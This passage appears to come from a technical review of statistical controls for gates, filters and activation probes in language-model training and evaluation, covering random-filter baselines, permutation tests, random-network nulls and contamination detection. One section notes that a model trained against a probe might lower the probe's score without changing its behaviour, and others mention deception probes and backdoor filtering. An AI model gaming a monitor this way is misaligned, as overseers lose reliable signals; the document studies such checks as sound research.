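Much of clipping's benefit came from shortening ordinary updates, rather than from catching rare, extreme gradients. Clipping at the 90th percentile, which affects only the largest gradients, gained 0.2 decibels with the spectrogram loss and 1.2 with the waveform loss, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 at the 10th percentile. Shortening ordinary updates may help because it makes most updates nearly equal in length, so no single batch has much more influence than another. At the 0th percentile, the network learns almost entirely from the gradients' directions. Each setting had one training run, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

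Later methods also adapt to recent norms, but without fixing the share of updates they clip. *AdaGC* (2025) compares the gradient of each block of parameters with a running average of that block's own norms. *ZClip* (2025) explains that norms often fall as a network converges, so a fixed threshold that suited early training lets later spikes through. *CAST* (2026) compares all three methods by counting steps whose norm exceeded twice the median of the previous 100 steps. Over 4,500 steps, ZClip had 75 such spikes, AdaGC had 6 and CAST had the fewest. Counting steps above each run's own 99th percentile would have given 45 for every method.

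A fixed threshold can also flag very few cases. In the training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, a threshold of 1.0 clipped only 0.16 percent of updates once training had settled. The clipped steps were isolated, and the paper attributes them to odd batches of text rather than to instability. Someone looking for problems in that run could examine the clipped steps one by one, whereas AutoClip at the 10th percentile would have clipped most of the steps in the run.

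### Dropping answers with a frozen probe

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each problem and learns from their rewards. A gate can select which answers the model learns from. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a gate against "reasoning theater", the text a model keeps writing when it could already give the right answer. To find it, they cut off the reasoning after each step and make the model answer immediately. Every step after the first correct answer counts as theater.

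They train an activation probe on these labels and then freeze it, along with a copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy reads each new answer, and the probe's average over the steps is the answer's score. The method, called ProFIL, modifies a common algorithm called GRPO:

1. The model writes eight answers to a problem. A checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
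2. The gate changes the reward to 0 for every answer that scores at or above a fixed threshold. This is 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for the other tasks.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Filtered answers count as zeros in both.
4. The gate sets the advantage of every filtered answer to 0, so the model doesn't learn from it directly.
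5. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct. In plain GRPO, the correct answers each have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1. If the gate filters two of the correct answers, the advantage of the other two rises to +1.73, and the wrong answers move to −0.58. These values would be the same if the gate had picked the two at random. A gate driven by noise therefore changes how strongly the model learns from every answer in the group, including those it doesn't filter. If it filters all four correct answers, the model learns nothing from the problem.

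### What a percentile gate would have shown

Parekh and Goyal also calculated that during training on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a threshold of 0.5 would have dropped 59 percent of answers at step 320 and 13 percent at step 440.

A percentile gate set to drop the top 59 percent would have dropped 590 answers at both steps, so its log would have shown no decline in theatre. At the later step, 460 of those 590 answers would have scored below 0.5, and the fixed gate let them through. Even if the theatre had disappeared, the percentile gate would have kept withholding rewards from correct answers.

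Parekh and Goyal don't say which training runs these two points came from, so ProFIL may not have caused the whole decline. Their comparison of finished models is clearer, with 32.8 percent of answers to the test problems scoring at least 0.5 after plain GRPO and 13.0 percent after ProFIL.

### Checks from outside the probe

A model trained against a probe might learn to lower the probe's score without writing any less theatre, so Parekh and Goyal also used judges that never saw the scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49 of 100 programming answers as faithful after plain GRPO and 73 of 100 after ProFIL. A second judge compared answers in pairs and found more padding in the plain GRPO answer in 71 percent of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57 percent on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result could be due to chance if the judge saw one pair for each of the 131 test problems there.

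Parekh and Goyal also trained a model with a penalty on length. It wrote the shortest programming answers of the three models, but 37.4 percent of them scored above 0.9, the strict cutoff used for evaluation, compared with 26.7 percent after plain GRPO and 7.6 percent after ProFIL. Pressure to be brief therefore doesn't explain the fall in theatre after ProFIL.

Parekh and Goyal do not report a comparison with a random filter of equal size. Such a filter would not systematically favour answers without theatre, so it probably could not explain that fall either. The missing comparison matters more for accuracy, which rose from 77.8 to 83.0 percent on GSM8K with one training run per method. On LiveCodeBench, the final model solved about 24 of the 131 problems, compared with 28 for plain GRPO.

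For a fair comparison, a random filter would also have to remove the same number of correct answers. In the plain GRPO model's programming answers, the third with the most theatre were correct about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for the third with the least. ProFIL therefore withholds reward from correct answers more often than a random filter would.

### Random filters at 5 and 10 percent

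Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, did include random filters. Their own method computes the gradient that each training example would produce and drops the example if its gradient points against the average of the batch:

score of example j = (average gradient of the batch) · (gradient of example j)

The method removes any example with a negative score. The score compares the example's gradient with an average that includes that same gradient, which raises the score, so a second version leaves the example's own gradient out of the average. Neither version removes a preset share of examples.

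Jia and colleagues compared these rules with removing 5 or 10 percent of examples, either at random or by reward. One set of tests used GRPO on GSM8K, where the reward filter removed the answers with the lowest advantage. Another trained a model on pairs of responses, with one in each pair labelled as better, and the reward filter used the model's own preference between the two. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

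| Filter | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, rewards reversed in 20% of groups | Preferences, clean | Preferences, 40% of pairs corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 47.3 ± 0.9 | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 43.0 ± 1.6 |
| Random 5% | 52.1 ± 3.4 | 41.0 ± 20.3 | 54.5 ± 0.2 | 42.3 ± 1.4 |
| Random 10% | 45.1 ± 11.8 | 51.3 ± 4.3 | 54.2 ± 0.6 | 43.3 ± 1.2 |
| Reward 5% | 45.2 ± 21.0 | 44.4 ± 16.9 | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 46.8 ± 1.9 |
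| Reward 10% | 49.7 ± 11.3 | 37.8 ± 19.8 | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 1.5 |
| Gradient | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 54.1 ± 1.4 | 56.2 ± 0.2 | 44.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gradient, own part left out | 54.2 ± 1.4 | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 56.8 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 2.1 |

On clean GSM8K, dropping 5 percent of answers at random raised average accuracy by 3.8 points. A researcher who tested a useless detector at that rate and compared it only with no filter could have reported the gain as a success. ProFIL's gain of 5.2 points on GSM8K is not much larger, though it came from a different, larger model.

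The results for random removal are also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed. For example, four runs at 50 percent and one at 5 percent would give almost exactly the table's 41.0 ± 20.3. The gradient rule's 2.8-point lead over random removal on clean GSM8K is therefore uncertain, although its steadiness from run to run is itself an advantage.

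The preference tests are easier to interpret. Random removal changed accuracy by less than a point, so the gains from the other filters must come from which pairs they removed. With 40 percent of pairs corrupted, the reward filter raised accuracy by 5.6 points at the 10 percent rate, and the second gradient rule raised it by 9.0.

The random filters dropped examples at preset rates, and the gradient rules may have dropped far more, so the two are not matched. A rule with a threshold of zero can still drop examples when there is no signal. If the gradients in a batch pointed in unrelated directions, about half of the second rule's scores would be negative, and it would drop those examples. A matched control would drop as many examples from each batch as the gradient rule did.

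### A gate tuned on simulated groups without a signal

Developers can also measure what a gate does on noise before they use it. *SCA* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. In training, the agent tries five clicks for the same instruction, and each click earns a reward of 1 if it hits the target and 0 if it misses. Plain GRPO treats all the misses alike. SCA predicts each click's reward from the positions and rewards of the other four, then adjusts the click's credit based on how its actual reward compares with the prediction.

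With so few clicks, position can seem to predict reward by chance. A gate therefore measures how well the pattern predicts clicks left out of the fit. It applies no adjustment if this score is 0.80 or lower, the full adjustment at 0.99, and a partial one in between.

Yang and colleagues chose these two values from nine candidate pairs, using 10,000 simulated groups for each of 17 scenarios. In the five scenarios where hits were unrelated to position, the gate had to be active for at most 10 percent of clicks and nearly fully active for at most 2 percent. A gate that was never active would pass that test, so they added a second one. In scenarios with a clean signal, the share of clicks for which the gate was active had to exceed the chance level by at least 1 percentage point. They calculated the chance level by label permutation, averaging over every way of assigning the same number of hits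 to the same positions (ten ways for two hits among five clicks).

The chosen gate passed both tests on new simulated groups. It activated on at most 7.9 percent of clicks in groups without a signal, and the rate was at least 1.6 percentage points higher in groups with one. At those limits, only about one in six activations in groups with a signal would be due to the signal. Adjusting one click's credit also changes the credit of the other four in its group, because the method rescales the whole group. If no two activations fell in the same group, a rate of 7.9 percent of clicks would affect almost 40 percent of groups.

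It is also unclear whether the trained agents used this gate. In one place, the paper gives the range from 0.80 to 0.99 as the training setting, but in another it gives a different measure with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. The full method averaged 26.1 percent on a benchmark of professional software, compared with a published 25.2 percent for an earlier agent. The comparison did not include a random gate, so the difference is weak evidence about the gate's effect.

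### Replacing a few tokens

Other gates change a model's answers as it writes them, without changing the model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a small model solves mathematics problems, but a larger model generates single tokens when a gate fires. The gate uses a score that is high when the small model gives high probability to tokens to which the larger model gives low probability. It fires when the score exceeds both a percentile threshold, set on 500 GSM8K training problems, and a certain multiple of the average of the previous 64 scores.

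Shen and colleagues ran the gate with thresholds set for the top 3 and 5 percent of tokens, and calculated thresholds for the top 1 percent only to compare datasets. In use, the larger model wrote about 4 percent of tokens at the first setting and about 13 percent at the second. The second test can only reduce the number of firings, so the scores in use must have been higher than on the calibration text. This is partly because datasets differ. The cutoff for the top 3 percent was 0.47 on GSM8K but 1.31 on AIME25, a set of competition problems, so a GSM8K threshold flags more than 3 percent of tokens on AIME25. The second test also became looser between the two settings, as its factor on GSM8K fell from 3.1 to 1.6.

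A stronger model's tokens could help at any position, so Shen and colleagues also replaced tokens at randomly chosen positions. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Tokens from the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| About 4%, chosen by the gate | 29.1% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 17.7% |
| About 13%, chosen by the gate | 52.4% |
| 15%, chosen at random | 20.1% |
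| 25%, chosen at random | 26.4% |
| 25%, all at the start | 25.7% |

Replacing a random 25 percent of tokens doubled accuracy, so an improvement over the small model alone would not have shown that the gate finds important tokens. The gate did better replacing 4 percent of tokens than random replacement did with six times as many, though there was no random run at 4 percent. At 13 percent, the gate gained 39 points, while the random runs on either side suggest that chance replacement would have gained about 6. This is strong evidence that the score picks out tokens that matter, at least in mathematics. On 50 difficult science questions, however, a gate that replaced about 1 percent of tokens lowered accuracy from 22.5 to 18.8 percent.

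### Random gates for self-correction

A gate can also decide when a model should revise its answer, usually when its confidence is low. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the change in accuracy:

gain = (share initially wrong × recall × repair rate) − (share initially right × false positive rate × damage rate)

Here the signal is a wrong answer, and the gate flags an answer by sending it for revision. The repair rate is the share of revised wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of revised right answers that become wrong.

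For a random gate, recall and the false positive rate both equal the trigger rate, so on average

gain of a random gate = trigger rate × gain from always revising.

Suppose a model gets 70 percent of answers right, and revision repairs 40 percent of the wrong ones and damages 10 percent of the right ones. Revising every answer raises accuracy by 5 points, and revising a random 20 percent raises it by 1. A gate that also triggers on 20 percent of answers, but flags 40 percent of the wrong ones and 11.4 percent of the right ones, raises accuracy by 4 points. Only 3 of those points come from selecting answers better than chance, since the random gate gains the other point.

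Some of the gain may not come from better answers. Chen and colleagues found that always revising raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, by 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But the scoring program could not read about a fifth of the initial answers and had marked them wrong. Among questions where it could read both answers, changed answers contributed only 0.8 points. Revision had mostly given the model a second chance to write its answer in the expected format. By the formula, a random gate that triggered on 20 percent of answers would gain 2.9 points on this test, even though it cannot detect errors.

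Chen and colleagues tested confidence gates on 25 combinations of model and task, using a random gate with the same trigger rate as one of the baselines. In their exploratory analysis, selective revision looked worthwhile for only one combination, the 9-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA. They had fixed the confidence measure beforehand and chosen the threshold on half of the 400 questions. On the other half, the gate beat the better of two baselines, always revising and never revising, by 0.5 points, or one answer in 200. It had no significant advantage over the random gate.

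## Probes tested against shuffled labels and random networks

A random gate shows how much a procedure gains when its choices are random. Researchers can run a similar check on an activation probe by shuffling the labels it is trained on. A probe can have thousands of weights, enough to fit meaningless labels, and researchers often train one at every layer and report the best result. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how well it does by chance. Like the time shifts in gravitational-wave searches, shuffling breaks the link being tested and leaves the rest of the data unchanged.

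### The test step by step

1. Choose a statistic T that rises with the strength of the signal, such as the AUROC on held-out cases, and compute it with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels. This includes training the probe, choosing the layer and setting the threshold. Record the new T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results, which form the null distribution.
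5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

The extra 1s count the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the cases, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, and its T is equally likely to take any rank among the 1 + B values. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or lower is then at most 5 percent, whatever B is.

The number of shuffles, B, limits how small p can get. With 20 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the probe is perfect. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffles, and 0.001 requires at least 999.

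A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect, so some researchers also require a minimum difference in accuracy. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether probes can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models. They ran each kind of probe 100 times and used a t-test to compare its accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels. With that many runs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so they counted a probe as successful only if its accuracy was also at least 5 percent higher. They based this margin on probes that read the word just before the error, where the two sentences are still equally grammatical and the difference ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 percent.

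### Why the alert rate cannot be the statistic

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 held-out cases, 100 of which have the signal, and the researcher flags the top 5 percent. That gives 50 flags with the real labels and 50 after every shuffle, because the researcher resets the threshold for each new set of scores. A permutation test on the number of flags, with B shuffles, therefore gives p = (1 + B) / (1 + B) = 1, even for a perfect probe.

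Recall does differ between a perfect probe and one trained on shuffled labels. All 50 cases the perfect probe flags have the signal, so it catches 50 of the 100 cases that do, a recall of 50 percent. The shuffled-label probe would catch only about 5, and its AUROC would be about 0.5 instead of 1. For a filter or a gate, the statistic can measure a downstream effect, such as how often a backdoor attack still succeeds after filtering.

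Keeping the trained probe and resampling only the test cases is faster than retraining the probe after every shuffle, but it ignores chance variation from training. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared the two methods in simulations without a signal. At a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the false positive rate was up to 9 percent when the trained probe was kept and 2 to 2.5 percent when the probe was retrained on shuffled labels.

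Some probes can be retrained quickly. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear method that computes predictions by multiplying a matrix by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so the software computes it once and then does one multiplication per shuffle. In one timing test, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after about 7 seconds of preparation, while retraining from scratch would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

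### Shuffling grouped data

The p-value is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that without a signal, every arrangement the shuffle can produce is as likely as the real one. Grouped data often violate this condition.

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested probes on five networks pretrained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One dataset has recordings from 65 people, some with Alzheimer's disease and some healthy, which Zare cut into 13,170 four-second segments. Because all of a person's segments have the same diagnosis, Zare shuffled the 65 diagnoses among the people and gave each person's new diagnosis to all of that person's segments. Shuffling the segments' diagnoses separately would have given the same person both diagnoses.

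Shuffling labels by person instead of by segment greatly changes how significant a result looks. If the 13,170 segments were independent, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005 by chance. With whole people shuffled, the null AUROCs for a network called BIOT had a standard deviation of 0.073. An AUROC of 0.60 would therefore be 20 standard deviations from chance if segments were treated as independent, but unremarkable if whole people were shuffled.

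An AUROC well above 0.5 can still fail the shuffled-label test when the sample is small. Zare averaged each person's segments and used the REVE network to separate 36 people with Alzheimer's from 23 with frontotemporal dementia. The AUROC was 0.670, but 9 of 100 label shuffles scored at least as high, so p was 10/101, or 0.099.

In other data the label varies within each group, so the shuffle should stay inside the groups. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, studied Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They tested how early in its 48 layers a probe can identify the residues, or building blocks, that line a protein's binding pocket. About one residue in 15 lines a pocket. They shuffled the labels within each protein, so every protein kept its number of pocket residues. Shuffling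 across proteins would also have changed the sizes of the pockets, which would have lowered the threshold for a reason unrelated to the probe.

### Runs of layers above a threshold

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times and applied each shuffle at all 48 layers. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a shuffle that happens to give the probe a high score at one layer tends to do so at the next. Using separate shuffles for each layer would have hidden this correlation.

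At each layer, they ranked the 100 null scores from lowest to highest and used the 96th as the threshold. Unless scores tie, exactly four of the 100 exceed it, which is circular in the same way as a batch setting its own percentile threshold. They therefore tested each null run against thresholds built from the other 99 to measure how often noise would trigger their rules. The table's last column gives the rates expected if the layers were independent and each layer's score had a 5 percent chance of exceeding its threshold.

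| Rule for reporting a signal | Null runs that trigger it | Expected with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer above its threshold | About 70% | 91% |
| Three layers in a row | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| Five layers in a row | 4–7% | 0.001% |

A rule that requires three layers in a row is some 20 to 30 times as likely to be met by chance as a calculation for independent layers would suggest, because the layers are correlated. When the researchers simulated strongly correlated layers and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards, the rule placed the start of the signal at stage 1. Because of these simulations, they chose to require five layers in a row instead. They made this choice before looking at any real activations.

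With the real labels, all 48 layers exceeded their thresholds in each of the four groups of proteins. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information about pockets, and that this information is already present after the first layer. It also meant that the starting layer, the study's main measure, was the same for every group and could not distinguish them.

### Choosing the best layer

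Reporting only the best layer inflates scores in a similar way. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. They had another model rewrite the questions and answers in four styles, such as textbook prose and clinical notes. They put a probe at every second layer and reported the best layer for each model and style.

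Probes retrained on shuffled labels as a sanity check had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the best layer, the average was 0.557, and one case reached 0.622. With real labels, the best-layer scores were between 0.71 and 0.77.

Luck can explain the rise from 0.488 to 0.557. On a test set of 200 answers, half of them correct, the AUROC of a useless score typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. The highest of 16 independent values would average about 0.57. The study probed 13 to 17 layers in each model, although the layers' scores were not independent.

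A best-layer score should therefore be compared with the best-layer scores of the shuffled probes. By that standard, the real probes still score clearly higher overall, but by less than a comparison with 0.488 would suggest. The gap is narrow on held-out questions in the style of clinical notes, where the four models scored 0.607 to 0.681 with real labels and their best scores with shuffled labels were 0.546 to 0.612. These two sets of scores may come from different test sets.

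A permutation test accounts for the choice of layer if its test statistic, T, is the highest AUROC over all layers, both for the real labels and after every shuffle. Suppose the best of 16 layers has an AUROC of 0.62 on 200 answers. Its p-value would be about 0.002 if the researcher treated it as the only layer tested, but about 0.03 if they compared it with the highest AUROC from 16 independent layers. Researchers can instead choose the layer on separate data, but this leaves fewer cases for the final test.

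### Control tasks and dead salmon

Shuffled labels cannot show whether a network learned the information that a probe finds, because the input words may already contain it and a flexible probe may learn to extract it. In 2019, the language researchers John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to address part of this problem. According to Braun, they were concerned that a probe's accuracy depends on both what the activations encode and what the probe itself can learn.

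In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe gets 97 percent of the real labels right and 92 percent of the control labels, while a simpler probe gets 95 and 70 percent. The first probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the second, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations.

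Another approach keeps the real labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result for the language model BERT. When the model's weights were random, a probe on its activations still predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance.

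The paper's argument is that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate and needs a test against a relevant null. For a claim about what a network has learned, it recommends giving the same architecture random weights, repeating the full analysis, and computing p with the formula above. Three experiments did this with 100 random networks each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
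|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Far better, even at the embeddings | The final layers clearly better |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before further processing. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Most of the location information the probe detected was therefore already in the embeddings, though the later layers added some.

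The comparison with random networks measures what training added. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, and a probe can detect it, so most of BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar despite these results.

Whether a probe needs to outperform one trained on a random network depends on its use. A company that only wants to flag negative reviews can use a probe that would work equally well on a random network, although a simple word-based classifier would probably work too. The case for a deception probe like the one on Llama depends on activations revealing something that the text does not. If such a probe did as well on a random network, it would probably be reacting to the words of the response.

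The Dead Salmons paper calls passing this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. In one of its examples, a small network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network gives the same answers when either unit is switched off. The claim that the output depends only on A therefore fits its behaviour perfectly, as does the claim that it depends only on B. To rule both out, a researcher has to intervene directly on the units, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

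### What each null holds fixed

A null distribution is informative about whatever the researcher randomised, given everything that stayed the same.

| Null | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which case has which label | Inputs, activations and analysis | The result depends on the labels |
| Labels shuffled within groups | Labels inside each protein or patient | Each group's share of each label | The probe can tell cases apart within a group |
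| Labels shuffled within bins | Labels among cases of similar length, for example | The link between label and length | The probe uses more than length |
| Control task | Real labels, replaced by one random label per word | Words, activations and probe | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Random network | All the weights | Architecture, inputs and real labels | Training added usable information |
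| Random later layers | The weights after the embeddings | Trained embeddings, inputs and real labels | The later layers added usable information |
| Random features | Activations, replaced by random numbers | Labels and type of probe | The activations carry information about the labels |
| Surface features | Activations, replaced by the words or their number | Labels and cases | The activations are more useful than the surface features |

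*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these nulls. It studies when language models acquire abilities during training, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". It compares its probes with probes on the untrained network, on the words of the prompt alone and on random numbers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56 percent accuracy on the main tasks.

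A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same data. When Zare used BIOT to separate people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, the AUROC was 0.836. None of the 100 shuffles of the diagnoses came close to that score, so p was 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles. But the same architecture with random weights scored 0.835. The result clearly depended on the diagnoses but apparently not on BIOT's pretraining, although Zare tried only one set of random weights.

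Pretraining can even lower a network's score. When Zare tried to separate normal cases, mild cognitive impairment and dementia in recordings from a South Korean hospital, REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones. On a seizure detection task, the pretrained weights did better, scoring 0.793 against 0.691 for random ones. One comparison with random weights is therefore weak evidence of how useful a network's pretraining will be for other tasks.

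### Confounding that survives a permutation

A confounder is something that correlates with the label but isn't the signal. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the confounder and the signal, so a probe that relies entirely on the confounder does well with the real labels, drops to chance with shuffled ones, and passes the test.

Zare's clearest example is a set of probes that predicted which of two datasets a recording came from. One dataset covered 88 people, including the Alzheimer's patients, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy participants. The other held 1,187 recordings from the South Korean hospital. Probes on all five networks separated the datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the networks' average AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506. The difference in dataset size did not explain the result, because the probes still separated the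 datasets perfectly with 88 recordings from each.

The probes had found a real difference, but this result can't show what it was, because the two datasets differ in equipment, preprocessing, population and mix of diagnoses. When Zare limited the frequencies and rescaled the signals to remove some of the technical differences, REVE still scored above 0.999.

Suppose a researcher takes all the dementia patients from one hospital and all the healthy people from another. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting which hospital each person came from. It would pass a permutation test with any number of shuffles, but it might be useless for diagnosing a new patient at either hospital.

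Data preparation can also introduce confounds. In the medical study, the language model that rewrote the answers tended to make correct ones longer, which the shuffled-label check could not have revealed. Mishra and colleagues found that word count alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77, a range that overlaps with the probes' scores.

They tested whether answer length explained the probes' performance by training and testing the probes on the original exam answers, where word count scored only 0.52. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.653, so length can't explain everything they detect. But the probes had averaged about 0.775 on the rewritten textbook answers, so length or another effect of the rewriting may have contributed to that higher score.

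Shuffling labels within bins can control for a confounder that researchers have identified and measured. If longer answers are more often correct, shuffling labels only among answers of similar length preserves that pattern. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use length to predict them, so the null distribution includes the effect of length. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, the null values could be near 0.70 instead of 0.50, and the real probe has to exceed them. To check whether a model's internal representations of words reflect categories such as animals, He and colleagues shuffled the categories among words similar in frequency, length and other properties.

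Passing a permutation test also doesn't show that a probe is better than a simpler method. On Zare's seizure task, REVE's AUROC of 0.793 was far above the null mean of 0.502, but a classifier that used standard measurements of the EEG signal scored 0.739. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points, so REVE's advantage could be due to chance. On the South Korean recordings, a classifier that used simple measurements scored 0.734, higher than all five networks. Zare therefore recommends reporting a strong conventional baseline and a random network alongside the permutation test.

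### Subtracting surface differences

Braun tried to build the correction for confounding into the statistic used to detect benchmark contamination. Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions from a test later used to measure its ability. The method trains a probe to separate a suspect set of questions from a reference set that the model has presumably never seen. If the model has memorised the suspect questions, its activations might differ between the two sets. But the questions may also differ in topic, length or style, and training will fit the probe to any difference that helps separate the sets.

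Braun therefore trains a second classifier on the nuisance differences, those that have nothing to do with memorisation. Its inputs include the words, fragments of spelling, text length and the probabilities that a separate language model assigns to the text. Subtraction then gives

excess separability = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the nuisance classifier.

Braun reports the probe's accuracy minus the nuisance classifier's but does not use it as the test statistic, although it looks like a measure of memorisation. The nuisance classifier's accuracy depends on how many features it has, and adding uninformative ones lowers it. In simulations without contamination, its accuracy fell from 65 percent with 96 features to 57 percent with 1,200. Because less was then subtracted from the probe's accuracy, the false positive rate rose from 3 to 99 percent. An analyst could therefore have made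 a clean model appear contaminated by adding features to the nuisance classifier.

Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, using a weighted sum in which the weights add up to zero. The accuracy of the nuisance classifier is the same number at every layer, so it cancels:

sum of weight × (probe accuracy − nuisance accuracy) = sum of weight × probe accuracy

This assumes that surface differences are equally easy to detect at every layer. When Braun made them easier to detect in later layers of a simulated model, the test gave false positives 72 percent of the time. The remedy was a placebo comparison between two halves of the reference set, chosen to differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. The model has seen neither half, so any pattern across layers must come from surface differences. Subtracting that pattern brought the false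 positive rate back to 5 percent.

On real language models, the correction caused a new problem because the placebo pattern depends on how the software randomly divides the reference set. Braun repeated the division with different random seeds in four tests on models whose developers had planted benchmark questions in the training data. The correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution. The permutation test had treated the correction as a fixed number, so its null distribution was too narrow.

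Including this variation makes the null distribution about 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide and raises the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. None of the tests found contamination, even in the models with planted questions, so a negative result from this method is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

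## Counting alerts above the expected rate, and thresholds that can stay silent

A permutation test needs labels, but someone monitoring live traffic often has only a count of alerts. That count can still reveal a signal if the threshold was set on separate, signal-free data.

### The excess and its error

Among N new cases without a signal, a threshold with a nominal rate of alpha should flag about N × alpha. If the false positive rate on the new cases really is alpha, the equation that joins the rates becomes

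alert rate − alpha = prevalence × (recall − alpha).

The excess is the number of cases flagged above the number expected if no case had the signal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases have the signal, and the threshold flags 95 percent of them (the recall) and 1 percent of the others (alpha). It then flags 95 cases with the signal and 99 without it, or 194 in all. If no case had the signal, it would be expected to flag 100, so the excess is 94.

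Chance affects the excess in two ways. The share of harmless cases above a given cutoff varies from batch to batch, with a variance of alpha(1 − alpha)/N. The cutoff is also an estimate from m reference cases, so the true false positive rate differs from alpha, with a variance of about alpha(1 − alpha)/m. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. An analyst who reports a signal only when the excess is at least z standard deviations can therefore detect a prevalence of about

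z × √(alpha(1 − alpha)(1/N + 1/m)) / (recall − alpha).

The table works this out for 10,000 new cases, with alpha at 1 percent, recall at 95 percent and z at 3.

| Reference cases | Standard deviation of the count | Alerts needed | Smallest detectable prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | About 199 | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 14 | About 142 | 0.45% |
| 100,000 | 10 | About 131 | 0.33% |
| Threshold known exactly | 10 | About 130 | 0.32% |

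With only 1,000 reference cases, most of the error comes from estimating the threshold, so scoring a million new cases instead of 10,000 lowers the smallest detectable prevalence only from 1.05 to 1.00 percent. An analyst who treated the threshold as exact and reported a signal at 130 alerts would raise a false alarm in about 18 percent of batches without a signal.

Signals at the prevalences listed as detectable in the table would be missed about half the time, because the excess is about as likely to fall short of the required level as to reach it. Even with an exactly known threshold, detecting a signal 95 percent of the time requires a prevalence of about 0.5 percent instead of 0.32. False alarms are also more common than expected. Under a bell curve, they would occur at three standard deviations about once in 700 batches, but with 1,000 reference cases the rate is closer to once in 150,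 because so few reference scores lie near the cutoff.

With a weaker score, the signal must be more common for the test to detect it. If recall is 10 percent and the threshold is known exactly, the smallest detectable prevalence is 3.3 percent. The test can't detect anything if the score is useless, because recall then equals alpha, or if the threshold is taken from the batch being judged, because the excess is then always zero.

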